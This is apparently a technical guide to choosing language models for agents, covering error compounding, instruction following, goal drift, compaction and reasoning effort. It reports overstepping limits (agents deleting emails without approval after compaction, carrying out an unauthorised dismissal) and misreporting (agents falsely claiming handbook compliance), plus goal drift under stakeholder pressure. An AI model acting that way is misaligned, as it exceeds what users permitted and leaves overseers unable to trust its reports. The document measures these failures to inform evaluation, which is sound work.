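# Choosing a language model for agentic work: instruction following, extended reasoning, tool calling and resistance to exhaustion

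## How agents use a language model and why errors add up

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short unit (a token) at a time. A chatbot uses the model to answer messages, while an agent uses it to carry out a task. The agent's software runs the model in a loop. At each step, the model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or searching a database, and then receives the result. This repeats until the task is complete. Agents repair software, fill in web forms and work through spreadsheets. A small task may take two or three actions, and a large one several hundred.

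The longer a task is, the more reliable a model must be at each action. A model that gets 99 in 100 actions right would be excellent at answering separate questions. But if each action has the same 1% chance of error, independent of the others, the model would complete a task of 100 actions that build on one another without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Four capabilities affect how well a model handles long tasks: following instructions, reasoning before it acts, calling tools, and maintaining accuracy and effort throughout.

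The model is also only one part of an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a model coupled with a harness, the software around the model. It divides the harness's work into six parts: what the model gets to observe, what goes into its prompt, how the loop runs, which actions are available, where files and notes persist, and who or what checks the outcome. A model has none of this by itself, so any measured success rate depends on both the model and the harness.

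### The loop on a small task

Suppose a company has a ledger of 98 expense claims and a folder of receipts. It asks an agent to compare every line of the ledger with its receipt, list each line where the amounts differ or the receipt is missing, and leave the ledger unchanged. The agent has tools for reading and writing files.

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, and the user's request, and sends it to the model.
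2. The model generates some reasoning (the ledger has to come first) and then a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness can execute. This one asks for the ledger file. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the end of the prompt.
3. The harness sends the whole enlarged prompt back to the model. The next output is a call for the receipt belonging to line 1. The amounts agree, and the model requests the receipt for line 2.
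4. At line 17 the ledger has 412 euros and the receipt 421. The model notes the difference and moves on without touching the ledger. At line 40 the tool returns an error, because no file has the name given in the ledger. Either the receipt is missing or someone misspelled its name, and the next action depends on which.
5. After line 98 the model calls the tool that writes the list of discrepancies. It then produces an ordinary reply with no tool call in it, and the harness ends the run.

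Commercial agents work in much the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that each query to the model in OpenAI's coding agent produces either a final message or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output and queries the model again. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an equivalent loop for Claude Code, which also ends when the model responds without calling a tool.

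Nothing in the basic loop checks whether the task is complete. If the model had produced a closing message after line 31, saying the other lines looked fine, the loop would have ended in the same way. GitHub describes the program that runs the loop in its Copilot agent as "purely mechanical" and says the model determines when to stop. GitHub also separates the signal that processing has stopped from the signal that the task is complete. A harness can add its own limits. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of tool-using round trips or the money spent, but neither cap applies by default.

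Vendors count these cycles differently. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the agent's final reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls, while Anthropic uses it for a single round trip, which may include several. A step, meaning one action by the agent and the result it gets back, is a less ambiguous unit. A run is a complete attempt at the task, from first prompt to last action. The expense task takes one step to read the ledger, 98 to read the receipts and one to write the list, so a run with no extra steps has 100.

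### The four criteria

Instruction following is doing what the prompt and the applicable rules require, including limits on format, scope and permitted actions. At line 17, correcting the ledger to 421 euros might look helpful, but it would break an explicit condition of the request. An agent's instructions also come from several sources. In the interface that Bolin describes, each item in the prompt has a role, and the roles have an order of priority, with system first, then developer, user and assistant. The instruction to leave the ledger alone still applies at line 90, when some ninety receipts follow it in the prompt.

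Extended reasoning, which vendors also call thinking, is text that a model generates to work on a problem before it acts or answers. Most lines of the ledger need very little of it. Line 40 needs more, since the model has to consider why the file is missing and how to find out, perhaps by listing the folder. Developers can often adjust the amount. Anthropic offers five effort levels and recommends the low ones for simple, well-defined jobs, because reasoning uses tokens and takes time. Developers choosing a model need to know whether the reasoning improves the next action enough to justify the extra tokens and time.

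Tool calling covers choosing a tool, filling in its arguments and using the result. A well-formed call can still fetch the receipt for the wrong line. Tool calling also covers failed calls, including those the harness refuses to execute. When Claude Code refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

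The fourth criterion, exhaustion resistance, is the ability to maintain accuracy and effort as a run gets longer. The term is not an established one, and it doesn't imply that models feel tired. Researchers can measure two problems it covers: falling accuracy, as when the agent misreads receipts more often around line 90 than around line 5, and early stopping, when the agent ends the run with required work undone although time, steps or tokens remain. These need separate measurements because either can occur without the other. For example, an agent could check 60 of the 98 lines without error and then declare the job finished, or it could go through all 98 and get steadily worse.

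### What can change during a run

A model does not wear out during a run, although the word "exhaustion" suggests that it does. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, stay the same throughout. The model also does not need to retain anything between queries. Bolin explains that Codex keeps its requests stateless by including the full conversation history in each one, with the old prompt as the exact beginning of the new one. The query at line 95 therefore goes to the same model as the query at line 5, but with a much longer prompt.

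If performance declines while the steps stay equally hard, the cause must lie in the context, the harness or learned behaviour. The context is the accumulated text, which by line 95 contains dozens of similar-looking receipts and any mistakes the agent has made with them. The harness matters because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including both input and output. When a run approaches that limit, many harnesses replace the earlier text with a summary, which is called compaction. If the summary leaves out the discrepancy at line 17, even a capable model cannot recall it. Learned behaviour means habits acquired in training. For example, a model rewarded for tidy endings might tend to wrap up once a transcript is long. It would have this habit from the start, but nothing would trigger it at line 5, when the transcript is still short.

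The distinction affects which fix is appropriate. A better harness can shorten or clean the context and keep the model from ending a task too early, but a habit learned in training calls for more training or a different model. The distinction also matters for testing, because later steps in real work are often harder than earlier ones, and testers who ignore this will mistake the added difficulty for a decline in the model.

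### The arithmetic of compounding

Even with no decline at all, long tasks are harder to complete than short ones, and a simple formula gives a first idea of how much harder. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separate two measures for this purpose. Step accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent gets a step right given where it stood before, even if an earlier mistake had already put it in the wrong place. Task accuracy is the share of cases in which it completes the whole sequence without any mistake. (Their own steps are small operations of looking up a number and adding it to a total, but the reasoning applies to steps of any kind.)

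They assume that step accuracy has the same value p at every step, independently of what happened before, and that the agent never corrects itself, so that a single error ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is p^n. To find the length H at which success falls to some level s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. That gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

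H = ln(s) / ln(p),

rounded up to a whole step. This is the paper's Proposition 1. For the expense task, a step accuracy of 0.99 gives 0.99^100, or about 37%, and success falls to one half at 69 steps. With 0.999 the task succeeds about 90% of the time and the 50% length is 693 steps.

| Step accuracy | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps | 50% length (steps) | 90% length (steps) |
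|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | near 0 | 14 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 | 11 |
| 0.998 | 96% | 82% | 37% | 347 | 53 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 61% | 693 | 106 |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is nearly equal to −(1 − p), so the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can manage. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of 0.9 percentage points, multiplies that length by ten.

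People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, in a slide deck that included the heading "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues argue that if small gains in step accuracy bring large gains in length, tests made of short tasks can make progress look stalled when it isn't. Both conclusions follow from the same equation, and which one fits depends on how close p already is to 1. Short tasks also make it hard to compare two models. On a test of 100 separate questions, a model at 0.99 makes one mistake on average and a model at 0.999 usually makes none, a gap that chance could easily produce or hide. Over a few hundred dependent steps, the same two models would perform very differently.

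The required success rate matters nearly as much as the choice of model. Raising reliability from 50% to 90% means cutting the task to less than a sixth of its length, whatever the accuracy per step. With 99% accuracy per step, a task can have about ten steps and still succeed 90% of the time.

### Repair

An agent can correct some of its own errors, so assuming that it never does is too pessimistic. For example, an agent that opens the wrong receipt can see the wrong merchant's name on it and open another. If p is the step accuracy and r is the share of errors that the agent catches and undoes, the effective step accuracy is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). With p at 0.99 and 80% of errors repaired, the lasting error rate drops from 1% to 0.2%. The agent then performs like one that makes a fifth as many errors and corrects none, with a step accuracy of 0.998, and its success rate over 100 steps rises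 from 37% to about 82%.

An 80% repair rate is optimistic for the agents studied in *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which repaired 725 of 1,403 errors without outside help across 1,259 recorded runs. They repaired 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The desktop rate ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both well behind today's leading models. With p still at 0.99, the formula gives about 64% success over 100 steps at the average desktop rate, 51% at the average web rate and 71% at the best model's rate. Even these lower repair rates improve the chance of success considerably.

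Agents usually recovered from errors quickly, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although one recovery took 78. An agent with a per-step accuracy of 0.99 makes about one error per 100 steps, so a typical recovery hardly lengthens the run.

These averages hide a large difference between visible and silent errors. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) identified the mistake that caused each of 619 failed runs on long desktop tasks, then had the agents resume their own runs at or after that point. Without a hint, GPT-5.5 had the highest detection rate, noticing something wrong in 38% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest recovery rate, at 24%. These rates are low partly because every mistake in the sample had already gone unrepaired once, whereas Duan and colleagues counted errors of every sort. They are also low because of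 the kind of mistake involved. Only a fifth of the causes were slips in carrying out an action. The rest were misreadings, bad plans and wrong decisions to finish, which showed no sign for a median of 17 steps. In the expense task, a misspelled file name produces an error message at once, but misreading a 421-euro receipt as 412 produces none, because the line then appears to match.

Delay matters because an uncorrected error can cause further damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs anything, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of repair at each step,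 the figure is about 60%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that the agent must repair an error before it causes permanent failure. With a 25% chance of repair and a 5% chance of failure at each step, repair comes first five times in six. If the error is undetectable for 17 steps, however, more than half of the contaminated runs will have failed by then at the same 5% rate.

Agents often have evidence of an error but don't act on it. Wang and colleagues also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in seven of the 68. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't show how often agents repair errors, but it suggests that many errors go unrepaired because agents overlook information they already have.

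### Where real runs depart from the formula

Wang and colleagues call p^n "only a baseline", and it is inaccurate for several reasons, some of which make its estimate of success too high and others too low.

In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, step accuracy fell as the run went on, partly because models without extended reasoning made more mistakes when their context already contained some. The general version of the formula lets the risk vary from step to step. It gives the chance of completing n steps without error as (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ), where λₜ is the chance that the run fails at step t, given that it has not failed earlier. If an agent's step accuracy starts at 0.999 and falls evenly to 0.98 by step 100, it completes the expense task without error about 35% of the time, but someone who had tested only the first few steps would have predicted 90%.

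Steps are also not independent, which tends to make the formula too pessimistic. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on small jobs involving web services, first singly and then in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single jobs, so the formula predicts that it would pass about 35% of the 20-job chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked the end of each chain and the earlier results it depended on, not every job. Successful runs used a median of 14 tool calls for 20 nominal jobs. The gap is also likely due to a model that handles the early part of a given task well tending to handle the rest.

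A made-up example shows how much clustering can matter. Suppose a model has a step accuracy of 0.999 on nine tasks in ten and 0.909 on the tenth, perhaps because its receipts are badly scanned. The average is still 0.99. Over 100 steps, the model succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, so it completes 81% of tasks overall, rather than the 37% expected from the average. Two models with the same average step accuracy can therefore differ widely on long tasks.

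Some errors are also harmless. Among the runs in which Duan and colleagues found errors and no repairs, 20.6% still completed the task. The completion rate was no better when only some of the errors were repaired (18.0%), but it was 60.0% when all of them were. These results are closer to the formula than one might expect, because a single unrepaired error usually makes the task fail.

The same task can take different numbers of steps. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, so errors can lengthen a run, which then leaves more room for further errors. Designers can also change the number of steps on purpose. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) observes that performance often falls exponentially with length, as p^n predicts, and proposes breaking tasks into the smallest possible pieces so that each becomes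 easier. By the arithmetic above, this helps only if the error rate per piece falls by a larger factor than the number of pieces grows. For example, splitting every step into five helps if each new step has less than about a fifth of the old error rate.

Finally, the formula assumes that the agent performs all n steps. An agent that stops early fails the task even if it has made no mistakes up to that point. Suppose the chance of stopping too soon is 0.5% at each step. An agent with a step accuracy of 0.999 then completes the 100-step expense task about 55% of the time instead of 90%. A test that scored only the lines the agent had checked would still put its accuracy at 99.9%.

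## Instruction following over a long run

The expense task sets only one explicit limit, that the ledger must stay unchanged, but an agent usually has many rules to follow. The system prompt, which holds the harness's standing instructions, might list the folders the agent may open. The user's request sets the job and its limits. Documents the agent reads can add rules, such as a travel policy that caps hotel bills. Other software imposes rules about format. If an accounting program imports the list of discrepancies, a friendly sentence above the first row may make the import fail.

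### Which instruction takes priority

The system prompt takes priority over the user's request, but text in a document or tool result has only the authority that the system prompt or the user gives it, so a receipt with "please correct the ledger to 421 euros" written on it doesn't entitle the agent to change the ledger.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on clerical work under a company handbook, including cases where it is hard to tell who has authority. In one task, the handbook lets only two named people authorise a dismissal, and a vice-president who isn't one of them orders a dismissal by email. The agent should hold the request and escalate it. In another, the user says that emails from the handbook's author override the handbook, so an agent that sticks to the handbook gets the task wrong.

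Models differ in how reliably they rank the system prompt above the user's message. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put one goal in the system prompt and a contradictory one in the user message that followed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. Where a rule appears matters even when no higher-ranked instruction conflicts with it. In *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), agents broke rules found in documents in 32.2% of runs, but only in 4.7% when the user stated the same rules.

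Format rules can also clash with other instructions. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and followed the one to output JSON, a strict data format. That made four of the others impossible to follow, because they depended on text formatting or letter case. No error message appears when a model drops an instruction this way.

### Accuracy per constraint and per prompt

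The simplest tests of instruction following use constraints that a program can check, so no human or model has to judge the result. IFEval (Zhou et al., 2023) established this approach. Its abstract, reproduced by LLM Stats, describes around 500 prompts built from 25 types of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply.

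A current successor is the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which Vasileva (2026) introduced in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. It has 36 types of constraint and combines up to 12 in a prompt. A typical prompt asks for an essay of exactly three paragraphs that avoids the letter "e", uses no word longer than eight letters and includes three specified words.

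Such tests can report accuracy per constraint, which is the share of all constraints that the model meets, and accuracy per prompt, which is the share of prompts in which it meets every constraint. Constraints combine in the same way as steps. If a model obeys each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of them in 90% of prompts with five constraints, 82% with ten, 67% with twenty and 36% with fifty. With 35 or more constraints, it breaks at least one in more than half of prompts.

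Following instructions is harder for an agent because a standing rule can apply at every step. Ten rules that all apply throughout a 100-step run give the model 1,000 chances to break one. To have an even chance of breaking none, it must have about a 99.93% chance of obeying each rule at each step.

Vasileva's results show how far apart the two scores can be:

| Model | Constraints met | Prompts with every constraint met | Number of constraints at which success first falls below 50% |
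|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |

Llama meets more individual constraints than Gemini, but Gemini meets every constraint in three times as many prompts because its failures are concentrated in fewer replies. The per-prompt score is the relevant one for an agent whose output must satisfy every rule.

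Across the 15 models, failures of different constraints were mostly close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.067, so multiplying the pass rates gives a reasonable first estimate. But that estimate is too optimistic if the 98% comes from testing constraints one at a time. Each constraint that Vasileva added cut the average pass rate to about 92% of its previous level. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* reports a similar decline. Models followed about 96% of instructions when given only one, and between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, when given twenty. In Vasileva's tests, asking models to plan before writing did not help. Letting them correct their replies, or choosing the best of five, enabled them to handle only one or two more constraints.

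### IFScale and the number of instructions

IFScale tests many more instructions at once by making each one very simple. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing a list of exact words. The list grew from 10 words to 500 in steps of 10, with five runs at each length, and a program counted how many appeared.

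At 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. OpenAI's o3 managed 62.8%, Claude Sonnet 4 42.9% and DeepSeek-R1 30.9%. The models declined in three patterns:

- Threshold decay: o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to 150 words or more, then declined and became less consistent.
- Linear decay: GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost accuracy at a roughly steady rate.
- Exponential decay: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped sharply after a few dozen words and levelled off at a very low score, between 7% and 15% for models of this type.

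Most errors at high counts were omissions. Models also favoured words near the start of the list, especially when it had 150 to 200 entries.

Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI agents, reran the original test in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* and found that current models reached 100% at 500 words. It then extended the list into the thousands. DeepSeek V4 Pro began omitting words at around 750. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half the words at 5,000, while GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to that length, apart from one dip. Beyond its limit, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used up its output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical.

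GPT-5.5 can include 5,000 required words, yet it fails more than half of Vasileva's prompts once they contain seven constraints. The type of instruction explains the difference. A model satisfies a keyword instruction by writing the word once, and nothing it writes later can undo that, but it can violate a ban on a letter or an exact word count at any point in the text. Vasileva found that compliance with constraints that need continuous tracking fell fastest as other constraints were added. An agent can also break a rule like "Leave the ledger unchanged" with one action at any point, so a high IFScale score is weak evidence that it will follow the rule.

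### Tests with realistic rulebooks

Real agents' instructions are longer and less tidy than these lists. *AGENTIF* (2025) describes itself as the first instruction-following benchmark for agents and takes its material from industrial applications and open-source agents. It argues that earlier tests of system prompts used short prompts and left out tools.

*HANDBOOK.md* goes further by letting agents act in a simulated company with files, email and other services. Each of its 65 tasks includes a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Every task changes details such as spending limits and who may approve what, so a model can't rely on a policy it has seen before. Programs then check an average of 12.7 criteria per task. Most cover work the agent should have done, and 28% cover things it should not have done.

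A run passes only if it meets every criterion. On the July 2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 at maximum reasoning effort passed 36.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol 23.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 21.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.0%. The lowest-scoring of the 30 configurations passed 0.8%. If every task had 12.7 independent and equally hard criteria, a pass rate of 36.2% would correspond to meeting each one about 92% of the time. Many runs failed by only one criterion, and allowing one miss raised Opus 4.8's pass rate from 21.9% to about 46%. However, the missed criterion was often important, such as an approval or a hold.

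An agent can find a rule and still fail to follow it. GPT-5.5 carried out the vice-president's dismissal order in every run that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one, it searched for the required authorisation, found none and went ahead anyway. Opus 4.8 checked who had approved a 7,500-dollar expense, but mistook the approver, a junior analyst approving his own expense, for the finance controller. In nearly all failed runs, the agent ended by confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook, so its own account is poor evidence of compliance.

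These scores don't isolate instruction following, because an agent can also fail by doing the clerical work badly, and there was no comparison without a handbook. The runs were also fairly short, averaging about 17 steps and 30 tool calls, so *HANDBOOK.md* tests how well agents follow a long rulebook more than how well they follow instructions over a long run.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures it in four models, each managing a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The researchers then pressured the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit, through news articles and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but never directly ordered it to switch.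 In another version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size.

The main drift score compares the share of the budget spent on suitable stocks with the share in an undisturbed run. If that share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. A second score records whether the agent failed to sell unsuitable stocks left over from the temporary goal.

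All four models drifted to some degree. Under pressure, with a plainly stated profit goal, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more emphatic system prompt substantially reduced drift but did not prevent it when agents had to switch goals. In those runs, GPT-4o mini drifted strongly after a temporary phase of 16 trading quarters, each involving several tool calls. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also drifted more as the phase grew longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 goal-switching runs, but in the hardest version it kept many it should have sold.

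Context length explained little of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, drift mostly stayed low. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replies. This suggests that models increasingly continue whatever pattern their context contains, even when this conflicts with the system prompt. The researchers call the result only suggestive, because most of the correlations in that test were not statistically significant. A further test supports this interpretation. When they emptied the context but left the portfolio as it was, drift no longer rose with the length of the temporary phase.

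In the 2026 follow-up by Menon and colleagues, newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of the same pressure. The researchers then had them take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the share-trading tests. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered well, so the effect depends on the task.

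Obeying the system prompt in a direct conflict did not predict resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B came third in the test of conflicting goals, behind the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the models most prone to inherited drift. Anyone choosing a model needs to test obedience and drift separately, particularly if one model will continue another's work.

### Rules that fade or disappear

A model can follow smaller rules less reliably over a long run even while it keeps to the overall goal. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models read a file of eight formatting rules at the start of a debugging session, then checked their replies up to 25 turns later (a turn is one user message and the model's response). Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 20% at turn 25. It included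 a required incident number every time, so monitoring only that number would not have revealed the decline.

Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less as a run goes on but keep following requirements, which is broader than the evidence supports. Detailed results exist for only four models, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, hardly ever broke a rule. In the other three, most of the decline was in following the ban on bullet points. All four still obeyed bans on the first person and on the word "however" at least 93% of the time at turn 25. The models may be copying their earlier replies, which would reinforce both including the incident number and using bullet points. Gamage thinks it more likely that the growing context draws attention away from the rules, but acknowledges that the experiment can't rule out copying.

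Compaction can remove a rule altogether. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without approval. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule. Repeating the rule right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. In wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such rules on average. A separate program that extracted the rules and attached them to the summary kept over 90%.

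Task scores may not reveal that an agent has lost instructions during compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Yet compacting more often hardly changed the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because the agents could reread their work from disk. The rules were only in the first user message. The harness kept the system prompt at each compaction, so a rule placed there would have remained in the context.

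### What to test

The agent that later deleted the emails would have passed a test of its first replies. Anyone choosing a model should therefore check the same rule early and late in a run, in equally difficult situations. In the expense task, that could mean putting an obvious typing error in the ledger at lines 5, 50 and 95, and checking each time whether the agent breaks the rule by correcting it. If real runs will be long enough to trigger compaction, the test run should be too. The test should include rules from each source the agent will meet in use, including documents and output formats.

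The late check is worth repeating with the rule restated just beforehand. If compliance recovers, restating rules automatically through the harness can probably solve the problem. If not, a different model may be better.

The results should include both the share of rules obeyed and the share of runs with no violations. Measuring the second takes more runs than people tend to expect. After 20 runs without a violation, the true share of runs with a violation could still be nearly 14%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 60 runs without a violation to bring that upper limit below 5%.

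## Extended reasoning between actions

Planning before writing did not help models satisfy more of Vasileva's formatting constraints. Planning is more useful when an agent must work out what to do next, as with the missing file at line 40 of the expense task.

### What reasoning tokens do

A language model generates each token based on all the text before it, so a conclusion reached in its reasoning tokens can shape the tool call or reply that follows. At line 40, the model might reason that the other files are named after merchants, that this merchant's name looks misspelled in the ledger, and that listing the folder would settle the question. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from the GPT-5.5 generation, a response may involve from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

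An agent can reason before its first action, between tool calls and before its final answer. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides at each request whether to think at all. Most of the reasoning typically happens in the first request after a user's message. Requests that only process a tool result can skip reasoning even at the highest settings, and the amount per request tends to shrink as a conversation grows.

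In the expense task, the agent would therefore do most of its reasoning before opening any receipts. The error at line 40 arrives as a tool result, and the model is most likely to skip reasoning after receiving one. Anthropic reports the number of thinking tokens for each response, so a developer can check whether the model reasoned at the difficult lines.

### Effort settings

Developers control reasoning mainly through an effort setting. Anthropic's levels are low, medium, high, xhigh and max. OpenAI's guide lists none, minimal, low, medium, high and xhigh, though not every model accepts them all. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, a guide to configuring agents across vendors, lists the same levels for the later GPT-5.6 family, except that it includes max and omits minimal.

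These settings are guidance, so a model on low effort may still reason at length about a hard problem. A separate parameter sets a hard cap on the reasoning and reply combined. If the reasoning reaches that cap, the developer pays for a response with no visible output. Something similar happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro in Arize's word-list test. OpenAI suggests initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

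Effort also changes what an agent does. Anthropic's *Effort* explains that at lower levels Claude tends to make fewer tool calls and combine several operations in one call. With long agent prompts and low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. A developer who lowers the setting to reduce reasoning may therefore get an agent that checks only 60 of the 98 receipts.

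Effort labels don't mean the same thing across models. Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 do different amounts of thinking at the same level, so comparing two models at "high" doesn't control for the amount of thinking. Defaults also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium and Opus 5 to high, so a developer who switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without specifying a level also lowers the effort.

For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic says that the high effort level provides most of the gain in capability, and that max often adds only a little over xhigh but is slower and more expensive. On some tasks with structured output, max led Opus 4.7 to overthink. The guide includes no scores to support this advice, and Anthropic tells developers to test several levels on their own tasks. OpenAI similarly recommends using effort to make small adjustments to a system after defining what counts as done and how the model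 should verify its work.

Such a test should use the same model, harness and tasks throughout, repeat each task several times at each level, and record success, tokens, cost and time for the whole run. Figures for single requests can mislead, because an agent that uses fewer tokens per step may need extra steps to fix its mistakes.

### What happens to earlier reasoning

A model retains nothing between queries, so its reasoning lasts only if the harness or the vendor's system puts it back into the next prompt. OpenAI recommends returning all reasoning since the last user message, along with the tool calls and their results. Fireworks AI, which hosts models from other developers, requires the same for models that reason between tool calls. The reasoning carries over from one call to the next but starts fresh after the user's next message. By default, reasoning from all earlier turns stays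 in the prompt for some Anthropic models, and only reasoning from the last turn stays for others.

If a user interrupts the expense task at line 50 to ask how it is going, the agent's earlier reasoning may disappear from the context, while the receipts and tool calls remain. An agent that had worked out a merchant's naming scheme at line 40 might have to work it out again. The agent can avoid this by writing important conclusions to a file.

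Anthropic also charges for retained reasoning, first as output when the model generates it and then as input each time it appears in a later prompt. Caching reduces the input charge by reusing earlier processing of the start of the prompt, provided that part hasn't changed. Changing the effort setting for a whole request can invalidate the cache, but several recent Claude models accept a change attached to a single message, which preserves the cache. A harness could use this to raise the effort when a tool returns an error, as at line 40, and lower it again afterwards.

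### Which agent tasks benefit

An early comparison found that reasoning models did much better than ordinary models at planning but no better at simple tool use. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) tested three ordinary models and five reasoning models on nine kinds of task, using the LaRMA framework. On planning tasks, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 94% and 91%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ordinary models, scored 60%, and GPT-4o scored 20%.

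Nearly all the models scored between 60% and 65% on choosing a tool. On making correct calls, the three ordinary models scored between 83% and 89% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86%, but DeepSeek-R1 scored only 16%. Zhou and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's low score to a tendency to make up data when real results were unavailable. They also saw reasoning models write out several future actions with imagined results, instead of taking one action and reading the real result.

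The benefit of reasoning also varied by task for the same model. When the researchers stopped agents from writing down a thought before each action, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 95% to 84% on simulated household tasks but rose from 71% to 87% on web shopping. DeepSeek-R1 overthought, or reasoned at greater length than the problem required, most often on the shopping task.

These results come from eight models that are all long out of date. Most tasks had only 55 examples, so one example moved a score by almost two points. The reasoning models were also trained differently from the ordinary ones, which makes it hard to attribute differences in their scores to reasoning alone. Reasoning clearly took more time, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about two and a half times as long per task as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

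Zhou and colleagues also tried having an ordinary model act while a reasoning model criticised its attempts. With DeepSeek-R1 as critic, Llama 3.1 70B produced correct plans 78% of the time, up from 51% when it criticised itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained less, reaching 91% with DeepSeek-R1 and 89% with GPT-4o as critic. A strong reasoning model may therefore be most useful for reviewing a weaker model's plan, while the cheaper model carries out routine steps.

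### Longer runs and repeated attempts

Developers can also use more computation by making an agent work longer or by running it several times. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on General AgentBench, a set of 496 tasks in search, coding, reasoning over long documents, and tool use. Agents had access to 301 tools on every task. The paper evaluated ten models on the benchmark and used five of them in the scaling experiments: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Next.

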